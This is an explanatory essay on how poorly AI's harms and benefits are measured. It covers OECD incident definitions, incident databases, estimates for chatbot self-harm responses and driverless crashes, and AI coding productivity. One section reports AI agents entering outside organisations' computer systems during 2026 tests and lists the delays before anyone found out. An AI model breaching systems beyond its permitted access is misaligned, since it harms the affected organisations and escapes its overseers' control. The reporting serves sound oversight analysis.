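# What is not known about the harms and benefits of advanced AI, and what that does to its governance

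## The four things a government needs to know about AI's effects

General-purpose AI means AI systems that can do many kinds of task. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Companies also use these models to build agents, which carry out longer jobs on a computer with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Governments have begun to write rules for these systems. They want to prevent harm without giving up too much of the benefit, so they need some idea of how large the harms and benefits are now and may be in future.

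Much of that knowledge is missing. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) argued in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, that nobody yet understands many of AI's actual and potential impacts well enough to identify the likely harms and benefits. Researchers still dispute whether some effects exist at all, not just how large they are.

Even AI's current effects are hard to determine, because they fall widely and unevenly across society and are hard to separate from the effects of other technologies or social changes. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of software that chooses what people see on social media. Some studies suggest that it has made online opinion more polarised, but others contest this. Only social media companies hold the data that a thorough analysis would need, and they have little incentive to publish it or do the analysis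 themselves.

Future effects are even harder to assess, because a government has to predict them. Yet it cannot ignore them, since it has the most influence over an effect before it happens.

People also disagree about what counts as good, and better data would not settle that disagreement. Almost everyone wants AI to respect privacy, but most would presumably give up some of it for life-saving medical treatments, and the amount would vary from person to person. Someone who cares most about total wellbeing will accept different trade-offs from someone who cares most about equality.

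Whittlestone and Clarke were writing when GPT-3 was OpenAI's latest language model, before ChatGPT brought such models to the general public. After several years of mass use, the gap has narrowed in places but has not closed. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for instance, but conclude that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited for most risks.

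### Harm, benefit and the words around them

The most widely discussed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out for the OECD after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. Their list of harms has four headings:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
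- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug. If the patient takes that dose and falls ill, it is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the mistake first, it is a near miss, which the OECD counts as a hazard.

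The definition of an incident covers more than malfunctions. A fraudster whose image generator works perfectly has still caused an incident. The definition also covers systems that are not yet on the market, since a developer who trains a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright before anyone uses it. The paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also identifies incidents by their effects. Some categories depend on the country. Election interference counts as harm to critical infrastructure where the law treats elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere.

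A serious incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and a disaster is a serious incident that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope with its own resources. Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) later used the same definitions to build a 29-item reporting form, so that countries could compare cases.

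Even so, definitions built around events fit some harms poorly. Whittlestone and Clarke point to structural harms, which arise when a system behaves as its makers intended and society changes for the worse anyway. One example would be a gradual loss of trust in all sources of information, which has no particular date on which anyone could report it.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

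risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of size 10,000 is a risk of 10, the same as a certain harm of size 10. But few governments would treat the two alike, because a society may not recover from the larger harm. The OECD says only that risk is a function of probability and severity, which leaves room to give extra weight to catastrophes.

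Exposure is the number of opportunities for a given harm to occur: users, conversations, miles driven. Harm divided by exposure gives the harm rate. If one chatbot produces 100 harmful answers in a million conversations and another produces 200 in ten million, the second has done more harm in total but has a fifth of the harm rate. (Labour economists use "exposure" differently, for how far AI could affect the tasks in a job.)

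The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system or rule being judged. Comparing it with what did happen gives the effect of that system or rule. If a would-be criminal gets instructions from a chatbot that he could have found just as easily in a library, the chatbot has added little risk. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

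The same test applies to benefit, which is an improvement in people's lives compared with what would have happened otherwise. Whittlestone and Clarke mention a Google Health model that outperformed radiologists at predicting breast cancer from mammograms. The benefit to a hospital that adopts such a model comes from finding cancers its radiologists would have missed or found later, minus any harm from the model's errors. A capability is also not a benefit in itself. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites research on AI tools for managing forests and wildfires, which can help planners understand large areas while offering little to field workers who already know the ground.

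### An invented ledger

AI's harms and benefits can each lie in the past or the future, which gives four kinds of effect. Realized harm has already happened, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Scams and sexual images of people who never consented to them are well-documented examples. Realized benefit includes whatever patients, pupils and scientists have gained from AI so far. Anticipated harm has not happened, but someone expects it with some probability. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anticipated benefit is what people hope to gain from AI in the future, such as from drugs that it helps to discover but that no patient has yet taken.

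A hazard, such as a model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, exists now, while an anticipated harm is one that the hazard could lead to in the future.

Leaving out any of the four can reverse a decision. In a made-up example, AI has so far done 50 units of good and 30 of harm. The balance is +20, and a government that looks only at past effects might see no reason to act. Including an anticipated harm of 80, already weighted by its probability, lowers the balance to −60. Including an anticipated benefit of 40 then raises it to −20.

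The government then considers a rule that would remove 60 of the anticipated harm, at a cost of 20 in anticipated benefit.

| Entry | Without the rule | With the rule | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Realized benefit | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| Realized harm | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Anticipated harm | −80 | −20 | +60 |
| Anticipated benefit | +40 | +20 | −20 |
| Balance | −20 | +20 | +40 |

The rule improves the balance by 40, wherever the balance starts. If the realized benefit had been 500 instead of 50, the balance would have been +430 without the rule and +470 with it. AI would look highly beneficial either way, and the rule would still add 40. It is just as easy to mistake a bad rule for a good one because the balance is positive. With the same benefit of 500, a rule that removed 10 of harm and destroyed 30 of benefit would be a bad rule even though it left a balance of +410, because the balance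 would be 20 higher without it.

No rule can change the harms and benefits AI has already produced. They matter because they are evidence about future harms and benefits. If a harm occurred last year at a known rate, a government has some basis for estimating next year's rate.

A complete ban that worked perfectly would remove all 80 of the anticipated harm and all 40 of the anticipated benefit, which would also bring the balance to +20. A government that left out anticipated benefit would score the ban at 80 and the rule at 60, and choose the ban. With the benefit included, the two tie, but the ban gives up another 20 of benefit to avoid another 20 of harm. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the benefit and the harm consist of, which the total doesn't show. A government should therefore judge a rule by how it changes each entry, not by the total.

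The entries are also connected, because the ability that produces the benefit is often the one that carries the risk. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that write working code also help to create malicious software. This is why the invented rule reduces the benefit as well as the risk. But misuse and malfunctions also erode trust and slow adoption, so a rule that prevented them might increase the benefit. A government should not assume that every safety rule reduces the benefit, or that none does.

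### How governments have filled in the entries

Governments have not given the entries equal attention. Migineishvili and colleagues studied the reports of AI committees in 18 US states, all those that had published one at the time. For each of nine policy areas, they scored each report's treatment of benefits and of risks separately, as 0 if absent, 1 if brief and 2 if substantial, so the maximum for either was 36 per area. Benefits scored 30 and risks 21 in government services, and 23 and 17 in health. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture.

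The researchers also compared the risks in these reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 documents that classify AI risks. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the catalogued literature but in only 13% of the state reports. The risk of AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the literature and in none of the reports.

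The first comparison is more informative because it compares how the same documents treat benefits and risks. The second compares general policy reports with papers chosen because they are about risk, an imbalance the researchers acknowledge. Neither comparison shows that the committees were wrong. Depth of discussion measures how much attention a benefit or risk received, not how large it is, and a committee may have had good reason to write more about benefits. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive, which probably explains some of the pattern. But a committee that never discusses an anticipated harm is in effect treating it as zero, and probably few committees investigated the harms they left out.

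### Where a single number misleads

A figure such as 80 for anticipated harm may be little more than a guess, though it looks as solid as the 30 beside it. Suppose the rule removes three quarters of the anticipated harm and reduces benefits by 20. It is then worth having only if the anticipated harm is above about 27. A government that believes the true figure is somewhere between 10 and 200 does not know whether its rule helps, but it does know that it needs to find out whether the figure is above 27. Numerical decision models can help it analyze the choice further. Totals also don't show who gains and who loses, since the 50 of benefit and the 30 of harm may go to entirely different people.

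The invented unit hides the most. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short guide to its definitions, points out that money lost and numbers of people affected are much easier to count than damage to reputation and psychological harm. Harms also differ in whether they can recur and whether they are reversible. A government that insists on one unit will tend to leave out whatever cannot be converted into it. Migineishvili and colleagues cite work by Kaminski warning that regulation framed around risk can obscure the harms that are hardest to quantify and miss those that marginalised groups experience.

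Entries can still be useful without a common unit. An official can count deaths, record lost income in money, and describe a loss of privacy in words, then ask whether a proposed rule would increase or reduce each. The official must still decide how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce another, but others can then see that decision and object to it.

Figures can be missing even when AI's effects are visible. Those that look easiest to collect still depend on what someone happened to notice. For example, the incident counts in the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) come from press coverage.

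### The evidence dilemma

Governments must therefore make decisions about AI while many of its harms and benefits are unknown. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The abilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that do not work or that do damage, and may entrench them. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The problem is worse because major legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

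A government that acts early may give up real benefits to prevent a harm that was never going to happen. One that waits may get its evidence only because an anticipated harm has happened. Waiting may be tolerable where the harms are small and reversible, since people can learn from the early cases and correct course, but it is a poor way to learn about a disaster.

The dilemma is also worse for some effects than for others. Some harms have already produced many cases to study, but the evidence on harms from future, more capable systems consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which are the least understood, and do not attempt a comparable assessment of benefits. An earlier edition described the dilemma as one of weighing potential benefits as well as risks, in a passage quoted in *The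 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That edition also warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to mitigate the harm.

Besides acting or waiting, a government can set up ways to get the evidence it lacks. The California report proposes public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and reporting of adverse events.

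## Realized harm: what incident counts can and cannot show

Few laws require anyone to report harm from AI, and those that do cover only some developers and some harms. This makes realized harm hard to measure, even though it has already happened and so should be the easiest of the four kinds of effect to measure. People who want to know how much harm AI has done therefore usually start with public incident databases, which rely mainly on the news.

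The AI Incident Database, one of the two best known, is modeled on accident records in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post about something an AI system did. Human editors decide whether it describes an incident and group reports of the same event. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event", so their total includes near misses that the OECD would class as hazards.

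The OECD's own AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. It uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to estimate trends in AI harm. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it may count a story that reappears a week later as a second incident.

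By late September 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697, which is a serial number, not an exact total. The OECD monitor's latest total is about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many. The difference is partly due to definitions. When Mengesha and colleagues checked earlier in the year, 5,312 of the OECD monitor's 14,530 entries, more than a third, were hazards that had not yet caused harm. Duplicates and articles about general trends account for some of the rest of the difference. A German company has since merged seven collections into a register of 25,824 records, but several records may describe the same event, according to Heute's *Wenn KI versagt*.

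Both databases are growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm occurs, and incident reports often describe how it came about. The number of genuine cases on record is also a minimum for the true number, which may be much higher. The size of the gap depends on the kind of harm.

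### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Two of their examples show that some harms pass more easily than others. One is a fatal collision involving a driverless car, which a regulator investigates. The other is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

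1. Detection: someone must be able to notice the harm. Nobody overlooks a fatal collision, but a person who is refused a loan sees only one refusal and not the pattern.
2. Attribution: someone must recognise that an AI system failed. Investigators will examine a driverless car's software as a matter of course. A rejected borrower may blame her income.
3. Recording: a record must exist and survive. The regulator opens a file on the collision, while the lender may eventually replace its model without anyone having described what it did.
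4. Disclosure: the record must reach someone who reports it. Journalists follow fatal accidents, but no single borrower can afford to sue and the lender has little reason to volunteer the information.
5. Capture: the database must pick up the report. This is much more likely for a story that many English-language outlets carry than for one in a local paper in another language.
6. Scope: the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. A collision has a date, a place and a victim. A small disadvantage spread over thousands of loan applications is hard to enter as an event.

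The chances of passing each filter multiply, so modest differences at each one produce a very large difference in what reaches the database. Nobody knows the real chances, but suppose for illustration that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database (0.9 to the sixth power), but only 1.6% of the second. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 cases of the first for every case of the second.

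Some harms fall between the two extremes. Victims of a biased algorithm may get their case into the record years later through a lawsuit. Governments may keep incidents related to terrorism quiet for national security reasons.

Structural harms tend to fail the last filter even when journalists cover them well. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates each entry in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, therefore leaves out the disputed loss of jobs to AI.

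### Who submits the entries

Anyone may submit to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Seven submitter names accounted for 70% of them. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, but four named individuals had submitted about half of all the incidents. Two years later, Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 report submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of the contributors who corresponded with the database about their methods submit incidents that they happen to read about in articles.

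The most prolific submitters are current or former editors of the database, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of 962 of its incidents. In the study, one of them said they stopped looking for reports of an incident when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out.

When so few people do the work, their interests shape the data. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected that the focus on policing partly reflected what a small team of editors had chosen to submit. The database's own roundups show the same effect. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, editors added 108 incident numbers in the three months to January 2026 and 148 in the three months to July, an increase of 37%. But Atherton (2026) explains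 that some of the later batch came from working through older reporting. The later batch also includes a concentrated set of cases from Kosovo, which does not show that AI suddenly became more dangerous there.

The OECD monitor depends on news editors rather than volunteers, and editors prefer what is surprising or controversial. An OECD analysis of its data sorted the coverage into 14 themes and found that some, such as child safety or cyberattacks, can gain or lose attention relative to the others. A theme's share of coverage can fall while the harm grows, if newspapers cover other themes more.

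The databases also contain little information about what caused incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, a similar British-run collection, has a field for an incident's severity or cause. Editors of the AI Incident Database tried to fill the gap by tagging official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports with that tag and found that only five were official responses from a developer or deployer. None of the five contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

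### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

A change in any of them changes the count. Between 2024 and 2025 the AI Incident Database's annual figure rose by a factor of 1.55. Here are four of the many combinations that would produce that increase:

| What changed | Exposure | Harm rate | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
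|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People used AI more | ×1.55 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1.55 |
| AI became more harmful per use | ×1 | ×1.55 | ×1 | ×1.55 |
| People reported more of the harm | ×1 | ×1 | ×1.55 | ×1.55 |
| People used AI far more, and it became safer per use | ×3.1 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×1.55 |

If AI systems had become more harmful per use, a government would want to know what had gone wrong with them. If people had only begun to report more incidents, the total harm would not have changed. The incident count is the same in every case, so a government cannot tell from it which situation it is in.

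Dividing incident counts by something other than exposure does not necessarily help. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they have attracted more attention. But the amount of AI news does not measure exposure, because it grows whenever companies launch products or raise money, whether or not anyone uses their products.

Recent figures also tend to be too low, because editors keep adding incidents from past years. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reported 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, while Stanford's later summary reported 362. That gap is small, but comparing the last few months with the same months a year earlier will make the recent ones look safer than they were.

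### A worked example: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the harm rate from exposure, using whatever public data they can find. In their main example, they ask how many conversations there were, in 2024 and in 2025, in which a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

Exposure is therefore the number of conversations in which users seek such support, and the harm is a failed response. Because the estimate covers failed responses rather than suicides, it does not show how many deaths chatbots caused or prevented.

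A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2024 incidents included two instances of harm and the 2025 incidents between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

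Since neither database could support an estimate, they built one from other sources, in four steps.

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of its users were in the United States.
2. OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60% over the period. The researchers scaled up the ChatGPT figures to include the other companies. For January 2024 this means 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users. By December 2025 the figure was about 243 million.
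3. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot and every month. Their totals were about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI also published charts of how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations about self-harm. From these the researchers inferred failure rates of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. This gave about 2.4 million failed responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

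| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Harm (failed responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | ×0.55 |

(The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is right.)

On these estimates, chatbots became considerably safer per conversation, but failed responses rose by two thirds, an increase of 1.6 million, because so many more people were using them. A government that looked only at the total would conclude that safety was getting worse, and if it looked only at the rate, it might miss the additional failures.

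The researchers sort such results into four categories. A harm is escalating if exposure and the harm rate are both rising, and mitigating if exposure is rising while the rate falls. It is concentrating if exposure is falling while the rate rises, and receding if both are falling. The researchers classify self-harm linked to chatbots as mitigating.

They also estimate how secure that label is. They assume that the true harm figure for each year could be between half and twice their estimate, and that exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5. They then draw many random values from these ranges, mostly near the middle, and classify each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. The harm rate falls in roughly 82% of draws and rises in roughly 14%. They subtract the second share from the first and base the classification only on the difference, about 68%. This gives 58.6% for mitigating,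 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

These percentages look more precise than they are, since the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgments. If the researchers had allowed for a factor-of-3 error in the harm estimates, nearly half the weight would have gone to "unclassifiable". The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure.

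Harm here is calculated by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure mostly gives back that failure rate. If 0.3% of users had such conversations instead of 0.15%, exposure and harm would both double, and the harm rate would not change. The user numbers affect the rate only by determining how much weight each month gets. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's measurements of its own products, and nothing else in the calculation could reveal an error in them.

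Those measurements have gaps. OpenAI published nothing comparable for models older than GPT-4o, so the researchers assumed a constant 60% from January 2024 to July 2025. All of the improvement comes from the last five months of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI also measured its failure rates on conversations it considered challenging. If chatbots do better in ordinary conversations, the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high, perhaps by a lot. And some models get worse over long conversations, which matters because several of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages.

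Extending the figures to other companies is even riskier. Google had published no equivalent data for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, by May 2026. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use apps such as Character.AI that let them talk to invented characters designed to be agreeable and to validate what users think. The harm rate among teenagers on these apps could have risen while the average rate fell, and the estimate would not show it.

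Even so, the exercise is much better than counting news stories because it makes its assumptions explicit, so anyone with better data can replace them. If Google published its own failure rates, for example, someone could redo the calculation in an afternoon.

### Harms that nobody can yet classify

The same method fails for crimes. Mengesha and colleagues tried to apply it to cyberattacks on large financial companies in which the attackers used AI. The best source was an annual report on security breaches by Verizon, a telecommunications company. It recorded 117 breaches at large financial companies in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the year after. But its total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and most of those were at companies of unknown size. The fall from 117 to 50 probably reflects a change in which organisations sent Verizon their data.

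No available source separated attacks that involved AI from those that did not. Exposure was even harder to measure, because it would have to include failed attacks, and attackers do not publish their attempts. The researchers concluded that they could not classify the trend.

They reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Many victims would not know whether the person on a video call was real, so the actual number involving AI is probably higher. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body, which would make the true totals some 20 times the reported ones. Nobody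 knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it.

Harm from these scams has probably grown, but nobody knows whether each attempt has become more or less likely to succeed. The researchers lean towards less likely, because the number of attempts seems to have grown even faster than the losses, and they rightly don't base a classification on that guess.

The method also failed to classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, all of which had reached the courts or the press. State and local police carry out most of the searches, and no one systematically counts them. Officials can at least learn from an unclassifiable result what information they need to request. In this case, police records already contain it, so a government could obtain it without waiting for a better method.

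### Driverless cars, where reporting is compulsory

Governments can require companies to report incidents, as the US does for driverless cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule covers crashes that kill someone, put an injured person in hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, require a tow truck, or do a specified amount of property damage.

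The agency recorded 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Each figure is more than twice the number of incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide that year. Some crashes may be counted twice, because several companies can report the same one. Most of the crashes damaged property and injured nobody, and no journalist would have written about them, but the agency's record includes them because it does not depend on news coverage.

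Companies also publish figures for the miles their cars drive, though somewhat irregularly. An industry association's annual totals imply that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles on US roads in 2024. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and two different estimates of its share of the industry's miles, and they arrived at 187 million miles.

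| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | ×3.3 |
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | ×1.9 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | ×0.58 |

The mileage is the weak part of this estimate. The researchers averaged Waymo's 49% share of total miles with its 68% share of crash reports. If they had used 68% alone, their 2025 mileage estimate would have been about 137 million and the crash rate about 7.5 per million miles, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one. Their simulation gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%, compared with 58.6% for chatbots and self-harm, mainly because the uncertainty factor for the crash counts is only 1.1.

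To tell whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, researchers need to compare their crash rate with a human rate for the same kinds of road and the same severity of crash. A falling crash rate is not enough. Nor does the total of 1,021 crashes measure net harm, because human drivers would also have crashed on some of those journeys. Minor collisions are hard to compare because human drivers often settle them without telling the police, while a driverless car company has to report them. Ignoring this would make the driverless cars look worse than they are. Comparing crashes on city streets, where the cars mostly operate, with a national average that includes motorways could mislead in either direction. Deaths and serious injuries are easier to compare because they are nearly always recorded, but they are so rare that a reliable rate requires a great many miles of driving.

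Chatbot companies could supply much of the data that car companies do, because they know how many conversations take place on their systems and can estimate how many go wrong.

### How long news of a harm takes to arrive

A harm that passes every filter may still be counted too late for the count to be useful. In 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' computer systems, in some cases while the agents' developers were testing them. Others found out days to months later.

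| Case | Event | Discovery or disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government reportedly learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

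The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident and from Fortune. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency. Delays for Hugging Face are measured from the first day of the attack.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. The shortest delay in the table is therefore for the incident that the victim announced before the developer did. An organisation that doesn't notice an intruder has to wait for the developer to notice and tell it. On 1 August, six weeks after the Medicare portal incident, an Australian official could have searched every public incident database and found nothing about it.

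There may be many more events of this kind. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that AI companies have had at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would probably be hazards in the OECD's terms. Marcus is a prominent critic of the industry, and the total depends heavily on what the companies chose to log as an incident. But even if only a tenth met the AI Incident Database's definition, they would outnumber everything its editors have collected.

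Disclosures also tend to omit the records an investigator would most want, such as the log of an agent's actions, the instructions it received and the reasoning it wrote out. Investigators need these to find out why, for example, an agent entered a system it should have left alone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe that public databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the logs can contain private or commercially sensitive information. They recommend that developers keep the logs and give them to investigators on request. Without these records, an official may know that an incident happened but be unable to judge how likely it is to happen again.

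## Realized benefit: use, output and actual gain

The figures that people cite for AI's benefits measure very different things. A company announces how many people use its chatbot, a manager says her team writes twice as much code, and a hospital reports that it finds more cancers. To tell whether anyone has gained, it helps to separate four stages:

- Adoption: people use the system.
- Output: they produce more, or produce the same amount faster.
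- Outcome: something changes for the people the work is meant to serve, such as patients who recover sooner.
- Welfare: people are better off on balance, after subtracting the costs and any harm.

Suppose a hospital buys a system that drafts doctors' notes. The doctors' use of it is adoption, and any improvement in the thoroughness of their notes is output. The outcome might be that fewer patients receive the wrong drug. Welfare also depends on what the system cost and what else the hospital could have done with the money.

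A large increase in the use of AI may produce only a small increase in output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the US, but that this has increased developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code probably replaced code that people would have written themselves.

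Output measures can also understate a benefit. If AI lets a developer finish her usual work by three o'clock and go home, she gains free time, but the amount of code she writes doesn't change.

### Software: far more code, slightly more software

A gain is easiest to follow from one stage to the next in software, because developers' tools record almost every step. A developer saves a set of changes as a "commit" and submits one or more commits as a "pull request", which colleagues review before merging it into the main program. The team then packages the program as a release that people can install.

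He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company got there in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. (On the company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, the figure was 2.31.)

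AI may not have caused all of that increase. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. This estimate is still uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. When the researchers averaged the effect over all the months after adoption, they found increases of between 14% and 42%, depending on the statistical method.

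The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Over nine months, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856, and the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

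He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but some defects take much longer to appear. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because this company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. They did not measure the value of the added code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who seem not to use AI today would make a poor comparison, because many may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

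| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks: AI speeds up the writing, but people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how tight the limit is:

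output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Code and human effort both start at 1, which makes output 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are invented, and different weights would change this limit, but output would still be capped until people reviewed faster or AI took over more of the later work.

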